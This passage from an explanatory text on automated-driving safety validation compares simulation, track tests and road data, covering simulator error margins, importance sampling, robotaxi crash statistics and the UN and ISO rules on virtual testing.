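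Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to test on the track and ran each several times, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulation in 5 of the 8 runs (62.5%) predicted to be unsafe and 14 of the 15 runs (93%) predicted to be safe. The overall agreement rate of 83% (19 of 23 runs) hides this difference. A simulator that classified every case as safe would have matched 17 of the 23 runs (74%) without finding any failures.

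The sample is small, with only two unsafe cases run eight times in total. Even if all eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would be about 24% to 91%. Because the unsafe cases failed far more often than the safe ones, the result is good evidence that simulation helps to choose track tests, but it is weak evidence that a simulated pass can replace one.

Among the cases that were safe in simulation, one track run was unsafe. In simulation, the car in that case stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two clearly safe cases. On the track, the distance was 1.94 m in the first run and about 6 m in the other two. Another case gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs, so a single track run is not a reliable reference either.

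Part of the difference came from the track equipment. The platform could not start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this timing error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four recorded runs five times each, using the actual timings. They compared the paths by the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. A difference of 1 m at one point gives a distance of 1, as does a delay of 1 second throughout.

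The average distance between the real and simulated paths was 5.1 to 10.9 in the four runs, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among the repeated simulations. Variation between simulations therefore does not explain most of the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

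They also examined why the six unsafe runs happened. In four, Apollo's planning kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the only collision, perception failed and Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the car-following example, an extra one-second delay in detecting the lead vehicle's braking would raise the required gap at 20 m/s from 18.3 to 38.3 m.

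The study involved a slow turn and no car following, so its percentages do not apply to a sweep of separation and speed. Neither the dummy on the track nor the simulated pedestrian reacted to the car, so the agreement between track and simulation is not evidence of how well a simulator reproduces people's reactions.

### Other ways to compare

Track tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half day for about 25 runs. Using existing recordings is quicker. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search labelled recordings for moments that match a simulated failure, then check whether the failure persists with the real sensor data. If it doesn't, the synthetic images may have caused the simulated failure. The method suits perception faults, but a recording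 cannot change in response to the car's braking, so it cannot show whether the car would have stopped in time.

Small vehicles are another substitute for full-size cars in physical tests. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares virtual and physical lane-keeping tests on a closed track, using a small vehicle and a virtual copy of it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* cites this study as evidence that simulated failures may carry over only partly to a physical vehicle, and also warns that results from scaled vehicles do not automatically apply to full-size cars, which have different tyres, weights and delays.

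Testers can also compare simulators with each other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The system failed in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. Disagreement like this can warn testers, without a real-vehicle test, that at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a car that would crash on a real road can pass in two simulators that both overestimate tyre grip.

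Vehicle-in-the-loop testing helps locate the source of a difference between simulated and real results. A tester can run a case entirely in simulation, then with the real car braking for a virtual lead vehicle, and finally with a real target ahead. If the smallest gap changes at the second stage, the cause is probably the model of the brakes or the delay, while a change at the third stage probably comes from sensing. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a platform that combines a real vehicle with virtual ones. The platform's functions have been demonstrated on the real vehicle, but its measurements come from simulation, and a numerical measure of the difference between the two is still in development.

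Recent research has done more to narrow the gap between simulation and reality than to measure its consequences. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 235 studies, of which 179 propose a way to reduce the gap, 132 measure it, and 76 do both. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as the similarity of sensor data and the car's behaviour. A study that shows only that simulated images look more realistic does not show whether any test would change from a pass to a crash.

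### Validating a simulator for one use

No simulator is accurate for everything, so validation starts with stating what the simulator will be used for. For the example controller, the use might be predicting the smallest gap when the lead vehicle brakes at 4 to 8 m/s² on a dry, level road, with both vehicles starting at 10 to 20 m/s.

The tester draws cases at random from this range and runs them on a track, with a soft target as the lead vehicle. The tester then simulates each case with the values measured on the track instead of the planned ones. Otherwise, if the target brakes at 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance from 20 m/s is 1.7 m longer than planned, and the difference looks like a simulator error.

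For each matched pair of runs, the error is

e = smallest gap in simulation − smallest gap on the track

A positive error means the simulator made the car look safer than it was. The tester should set the largest acceptable error before seeing the results, and should not use runs that engineers have already used to tune the simulator.

With more matched runs, the tester can use the largest observed error as a bound for a larger share of cases. If the largest error in 59 random runs is 1.5 m, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error is no more than 1.5 m in at least 95% of such cases. With 20 runs, the tester can say this for only 86% of cases.

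The tester then adds the error to the safety margin. With a threshold of 0.1 m and an error of 1.5 m, the gap in a simulated run must never fall below 1.6 m. The run that starts from 20 m with the lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² has a smallest gap of 1.67 m, so it still passes, by 0.07 m. The shortest starting gap that the tester can call safe rises from 18.4 to 19.9 m. If the tester also uses a surrogate model to predict untested runs, the tester must add that model's error to the margin too.

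In the pedestrian tests, the largest error in the unsafe direction was 3.9 m, so by the same calculation a simulated case would need a distance of at least 6.4 m to count as safe. None of the seven cases reached that distance, not even the two that looked clearly safe. Better equipment for starting the dummy would probably reduce the error.

The error measured in validation applies only within the tested range. Suppose the real car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², while the simulated car responds in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 6.8 m/s². At 20 m/s the two mistakes almost cancel, and both cars stop in about 43 m. At 10 m/s the simulated car needs 1 m more than the real one, which is harmless. At 30 m/s it stops 3 m shorter, so the simulator passes some starting conditions in which the real car would crash. A tester who validated only at 20 m/s would find almost no error. Testing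 at both ends of the speed range or comparing the two cars' speeds throughout the run would reveal the problem.

Errors can also arise when engineers connect models that they have validated separately. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to judging simulations, including the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles. All five apply to single models, and extending them to connected models raises unsolved problems. For example, a brake model and a sensor model may each be accurate, but the link between them may add a delay of a tenth of a second that the real car doesn't have.

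### Simulators that generate the scene

A conventional simulator calculates each moment from positions, speeds and rules that engineers have set. A world model is a neural network that learns from driving data and generates the scene, including how other road users respond to the ego vehicle. This could help with traffic that doesn't react, but it gives the tester less control over the settings.

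*WM-Cov* distinguishes between the conditions that the tester requested, the conditions that the generated run contained, and the runs that are valid as evidence. For example, a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. In the main experiment, which used two driving systems and six types of prompt, the generated runs fully matched 304 of 360 requests and partly matched the other 56. On a different set of routes, they fully matched 74 of 80 requests and partly matched the other 6.

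The tester has to plot each run in a sweep by the values that occurred in it rather than the values requested. If the tester requests a gap of 20 m but the lead vehicle appears 17 m ahead, the example controller will crash when that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². A map of requested gaps would then show a crash at 20 m, where the controller is safe.

A run can also meet the requested conditions and still be physically impossible. If a generated lead vehicle goes from 20 m/s to a standstill in one second, it has braked at 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. *WM-Cov* counts a failure as valid only if it is plausible, replayable and not a duplicate. It also reports the number of valid failures divided by the total number of valid failures and rejected runs, so 30 valid failures and 20 rejected runs would score 0.6.

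These checks are better at removing false alarms than at catching a controller that passes only because the simulation is unrealistic. If the network generates lead vehicles that always brake gently, the controller passes and leaves no crashes to examine. To find such errors, a tester has to compare the generated braking with recordings of real traffic, and the simulated car's behaviour with matched runs on a track.

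### What UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 require

The UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

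Neither regulation applied to manufacturers immediately. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of that notice. The global regulation depends on national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party should begin to incorporate some or all of the regulation into its law, or explain in writing why it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for the global regulation on 24 June, and three abstained.

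Under both, a manufacturer has to run a safety management system and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale, in addition to the simulation, track and road tests. It also has to present a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. An amendment from June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the example controller, that would mean stating that the simulator is valid from 10 to 20 m/s on dry, level roads.

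The rules leave much of the method to the manufacturer. Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of Regulation No. 185 that requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their test coverage. Foretellix sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in how strictly authorities read the paragraph. Assessors judge whether the virtual, track and road results together are sufficient. One manufacturer might therefore argue for an error tolerance of 1.5 m and another for 3 m, and each would have to persuade its assessor.

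Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that would allow these tests to be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. A virtual test can do this only in part, because repeating a run in the manufacturer's simulator also repeats any error in its brake model.

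*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* reports that the older UN Regulations No. 152, 157 and 171 already allow virtual tests if the manufacturer validates the results against physical tests at the same facility. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* criticises the European Union's rules on simulation for fully automated vehicles as general and qualitative.

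### A standard for virtual test environments

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported its publication in November 2026. The method covers a simulation environment's performance, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because even an accurate simulator can give misleading results at speeds where it hasn't been validated.

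The document can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the document, hopes it will evolve to cover the latest simulation methods.

Work on the regulations continues. Documents from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include a European Commission review of the credibility and testing provisions that need more attention. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan said it is difficult to reproduce the behaviour of systems in which one neural network does all the driving, and proposed considering specific requirements for them.

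## From passed tests to a crash rate on the road

A controller that passes 98% of a sweep is not 98% reliable, because real traffic has a different mix of gaps and speeds. To turn test results into a crash rate, the tester needs to know how often each situation occurs on the road and how often it is dangerous.

### Frequency times failure probability

The conversion adds up the contributions of all the situations:

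crashes per mile = λ₁·p₁ + λ₂·p₂ + … + U

For each situation, λ is the number of times it occurs per mile, and p is the probability that the controller crashes in it, averaged over the speeds, gaps and other values found in real traffic. U is the unknown crash rate from situations the tester has not modelled.

Suppose a car cuts in once every 10 miles, and the controller fails in 2% of runs in an evenly spaced sweep of cut-ins. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 crashes per mile, or one every 500 miles. This rate would be correct only if every starting condition in the sweep were equally common on the road.

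Suppose also that the sweep spreads the starting gap evenly from 0 to 50 m, and that the controller fails only in runs that start below 10 m, and in a tenth of those. A fifth of the runs start below 10 m, which gives the 2% failure rate. In real traffic, perhaps only one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap that small. If a tenth of those end in a crash, the controller crashes in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, or once every 100,000 miles, and the sweep's failure rate overstates the crash rate per cut-in by a factor of 200.

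The sweep can also lead to an underestimate of the crash rate. If the failing region makes up 0.1% of the sweep but contains 1% of real cut-ins, the estimate from the sweep is one crash every 10,000 miles when the correct figure is one every 1,000.

The frequency of a situation, called its exposure, has to come from recorded driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used records from 98 sensor-equipped cars in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. In about 1.33 million miles, the cars recorded some 173,600 cases in which a slower vehicle moved into the lane ahead, or one every 7.64 miles. Humans drove the cars, so this rate may not apply to a controller that leaves longer gaps, which invite more cut-ins.

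### A random sample with no failures

By the formula for random starts, 4,603 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that at most one start in 1,000 fails. If the tester draws the starts from real cut-ins, and a cut-in occurs every 10 miles, the crash rate from cut-ins is at most one per 10,000 miles. This bound is weak, because the United States had only about one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles driven in 2013, according to Zhao and colleagues.

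A bound of one crash per 500,000 miles requires a failure probability of at most one in 50,000 per run, and showing this takes about 230,000 runs without a failure. These runs represent 2.3 million miles of driving, but the simulator skips the uneventful miles between cut-ins. At 22.5 seconds each, the runs would take 60 days on one computer or about 14 hours on 100.

The human figure covers crashes of every type, while this bound covers only cut-ins. If a tester bounds each of 20 situations at one crash per 500,000 miles, the bounds add up to one crash per 25,000 miles. The tester therefore has to either set a much tighter bound for each situation than the overall target or draw runs from all the situations together, in their real proportions.

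### Testing rare cases more often

Most runs drawn from real traffic are easy, so they add little information. Importance sampling starts more runs from dangerous conditions and weights each crash to correct for this. If f(x) is the probability density of starting condition x in real traffic and g(x) is its density in the test, a crash in a run starting from x has weight f(x)/g(x). The estimated crash probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

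In the cut-in example, one real case in 1,000 starts below 10 m. A tester with 1,000 runs could start half of them there, and about 50 of those 500 would crash. The tester weights each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one crash in 10,000 cut-ins. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 500,000 runs to see 50 crashes.

The method is less reliable if the tester is wrong about which conditions are dangerous. A single crash from a gap above 10 m would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate 21 times as high. If the tester had put no runs above 10 m, the estimate would leave out such crashes.

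Car following is harder to sample than a cut-in because the lead vehicle can change its acceleration at every moment. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) built a model of lead vehicles from 163,332 recorded cases. Every 0.3 seconds, the model calculates a new acceleration from the current acceleration and speed, plus a random term. The simulated ego vehicle followed at 20 m/s with a target headway of 2 seconds.

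To produce more crashes, they calculated the most likely sequence of random terms that would end in a crash at a given moment, and shifted the averages of the random terms towards that sequence. They chose the moment at random, since a crash can happen at any time. They weighted each crash by comparing the probability of the lead vehicle's whole sequence of accelerations in the original model with its probability in the test.

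With this method, 3,840 runs estimated the crash probability as precisely as 430 million ordinary runs, to within 20% at 80% confidence. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing each random term uniformly from a wide range, but after a million runs the estimate had barely begun to settle. Crashes remained rare because the lead vehicle's overall motion was easy to follow, even though its acceleration swung up and down.

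In a typical crash, the lead vehicle sped up and the ego vehicle accelerated to catch it. The lead vehicle then braked hard just as the ego vehicle overshot its target gap. Euro NCAP's tests at the time did not include this sequence, and a sweep in which the lead vehicle only brakes at a constant rate would miss it too.

Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole journeys. In their simulation of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, other vehicles made dangerous manoeuvres towards the ego vehicle more often than real drivers do, and weighting the results corrected for this. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate.

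### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Simulation can supply enough runs, so the weakest parts of the estimate are the exposure data, the simulator and the list of situations.

Recorded driving contains few examples of the most dangerous cases, so testers often fit a distribution to the data and extrapolate. In their lane-change study, Zhao and colleagues modelled the reciprocal of time to collision, which is large when a crash is close. An exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution, which can have a heavier tail, fitted almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler.

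That choice can have a large effect on the crash rate. Suppose the reciprocal averages 0.1 per second. An exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution with a slightly heavier tail can both put about 13% of cut-ins below 5 seconds. But the exponential puts only one cut-in in 22,000 below 1 second, while the Pareto puts about one in 1,800 there. In 2,000 recorded cut-ins, a tester would expect about 0.1 such cases under the exponential and 1.1 under the Pareto, which is too few to tell the two distributions apart.

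The car-following study has a similar weakness, because its random terms follow a normal distribution. Real drivers sometimes brake hard for reasons unrelated to their previous acceleration, such as a child running into the road. The 430 million ordinary runs used the same model, so their agreement with the reweighted result confirms the reweighting but not the model.

Suppose that in one of every 10,000 real cut-ins, the car would crash but the simulator shows a pass. These missed crashes alone would add one crash per 100,000 miles, five times the bound calculated from the 230,000 successful runs. More runs in the same simulator would lower the calculated bound but would not reduce the simulator's error.

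Testers can check part of a traffic simulation against crash records. When Liu and colleagues simulated traffic made up only of human drivers, it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The mix of crash types was also similar. These results support the simulation's overall crash rate between human drivers, but people may behave differently around an automated car. The simulation also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so Autoware's estimated crash rate leaves out perception failures.

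**Missing situations.** Autoware passed every cut-in and car-following case in a separate set of tests by Liu and colleagues. A tester who modelled only those two situations would have found no crashes, but Autoware failed eight of the other twelve types of test. For example, when a pedestrian crossed away from a crossing, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases. Even all 14 types together represent kinds of crashes that made up only 63.3% of those reported in the local county.

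The simulated laps also revealed a fault that a tester would be unlikely to think of. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck, but only if the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. Autoware's developers have since fixed the fault.

### How many miles would prove it?

Road driving avoids all three problems because it uses the real car and every situation occurs at its natural frequency, including those nobody has listed. The difficulty is the distance required, which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND.

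If a car drives N miles without a particular type of event, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 3.0/N. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rates that RAND used. To match each of them without a single event, a fleet would need to drive the following distances:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events |
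|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances, and a single death would raise the first from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Proving that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much more driving, because the tester has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock put the total at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which they calculated would take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

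In 2016, according to Paddock in Automotive Fleet, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Driverless taxis have since covered about 200 times that distance, but only after their developer had judged them safe enough to release.

### Robotaxi crash data

Waymo, the US company that operates these taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

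| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence of a lower rate of serious crashes, but Waymo does not list deaths separately, and 271.3 million miles is slightly too few to establish that its death rate is as low as the human rate, even if there were no deaths.

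Front-to-rear crashes between vehicles are the most relevant to a separation sweep. Waymo's taxis had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. For injury crashes at junctions, the reduction was 96%. The front-to-rear figure includes crashes in which another driver hit the taxi from behind, whoever was at fault. A sweep with a braking lead vehicle tests only whether the ego vehicle hits the car ahead, so its results can't be checked against this figure.

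Comparisons with human drivers also depend on what counts as a crash. A simulator counts any contact, but minor human crashes often go unreported. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes.

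A sweep estimates how often one particular vehicle crashes, so the comparable human figure is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A controller with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second.

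*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the IIHS, a US road safety institute, provides an independent check. The institute examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and picked out the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

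The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they must report their crashes but not their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies that report to the US road safety agency, but it can compare only the mix of crash types. A crash type's share of the total can rise even as its rate falls. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected of human drivers.

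Road data also apply only to the conditions the cars drove in. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's taxis use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude motorways, and its five service areas have little snow. The figures combine software versions from several years, so they do not directly measure the safety of the latest update.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

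Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award and co-wrote the braking-distance proof described earlier, argues that the robotaxi industry has no scientific method for proving safety. He said this in an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, "A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis").

A US company claimed 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which Sifakis dismissed as technically meaningless. In his view, a developer has to relate simulated miles to real driving and state the weather, roads and vehicle configuration involved. If 10 billion accident-free miles were a fair sample of real driving, they would imply at most one crash every 2 billion miles. By comparison, Waymo had a police-reportable crash about every 780,000 miles in the IIHS study.

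Sifakis's more fundamental objection is that automated vehicles, unlike conventional software, lack a theory that lets engineers show that their tests cover every possible dangerous situation. Without one, he says, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three.

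The argument is strong against simulated mileage, because simulating more miles does not reveal U in the conversion formula. It is weaker against road data, because a large enough sample of real driving can bound the crash rate without a list of every danger, just as a medical trial can measure a drug's side effects without predicting them. But that evidence is available only after the public has taken the risk, and it may not apply to a new city or a major software change, so a coverage theory would be most valuable before release.

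Sifakis favours regulation that tests compliance with set rules, which China is developing, over the American practice of letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. In August 2026 China issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027. Sifakis has an interest in the debate because he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company, in June 2026. Caocao plans to start with one frequent task, picking up and dropping off passengers, and to check simulation results against tests with real vehicles.

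### Combining simulation, track and road evidence

Waymo doesn't rely on mileage alone either. It says it uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether software is safe enough, and then uses road data to check whether that process worked. UN Regulation No. 185 takes a similar approach. The argument for combining simulation, track and road tests is that each makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulation supplies the dangerous cases, track tests show whether the real car behaves like the simulated one, and road tests show how often situations actually occur and which ones the other tests missed.

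Vehicle-in-the-loop testing combines two of these methods. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles. The car had various virtual crashes, as it had in simulation. In one, another vehicle ran a red light and Autoware braked, but not enough. They did not drive enough laps to estimate a crash rate, so the test supports the simulation's findings about types of failure but not the figure of one crash every 332 miles.

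A developer can check such a figure faster by counting near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Suppose the simulation predicts that a cut-in will leave the ego vehicle with a gap of less than 5 m once every 10,000 miles. A fleet should then record about 100 such cases in a million miles. If it records 300, the exposure data or the simulator must be wrong, and the developer can investigate before a crash happens.

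Regulators are considering measures of this kind. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 document in which the European Commission tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. The measure based on following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Because normal driving is far more common than crashes, most alarms from such a measure would still be false.
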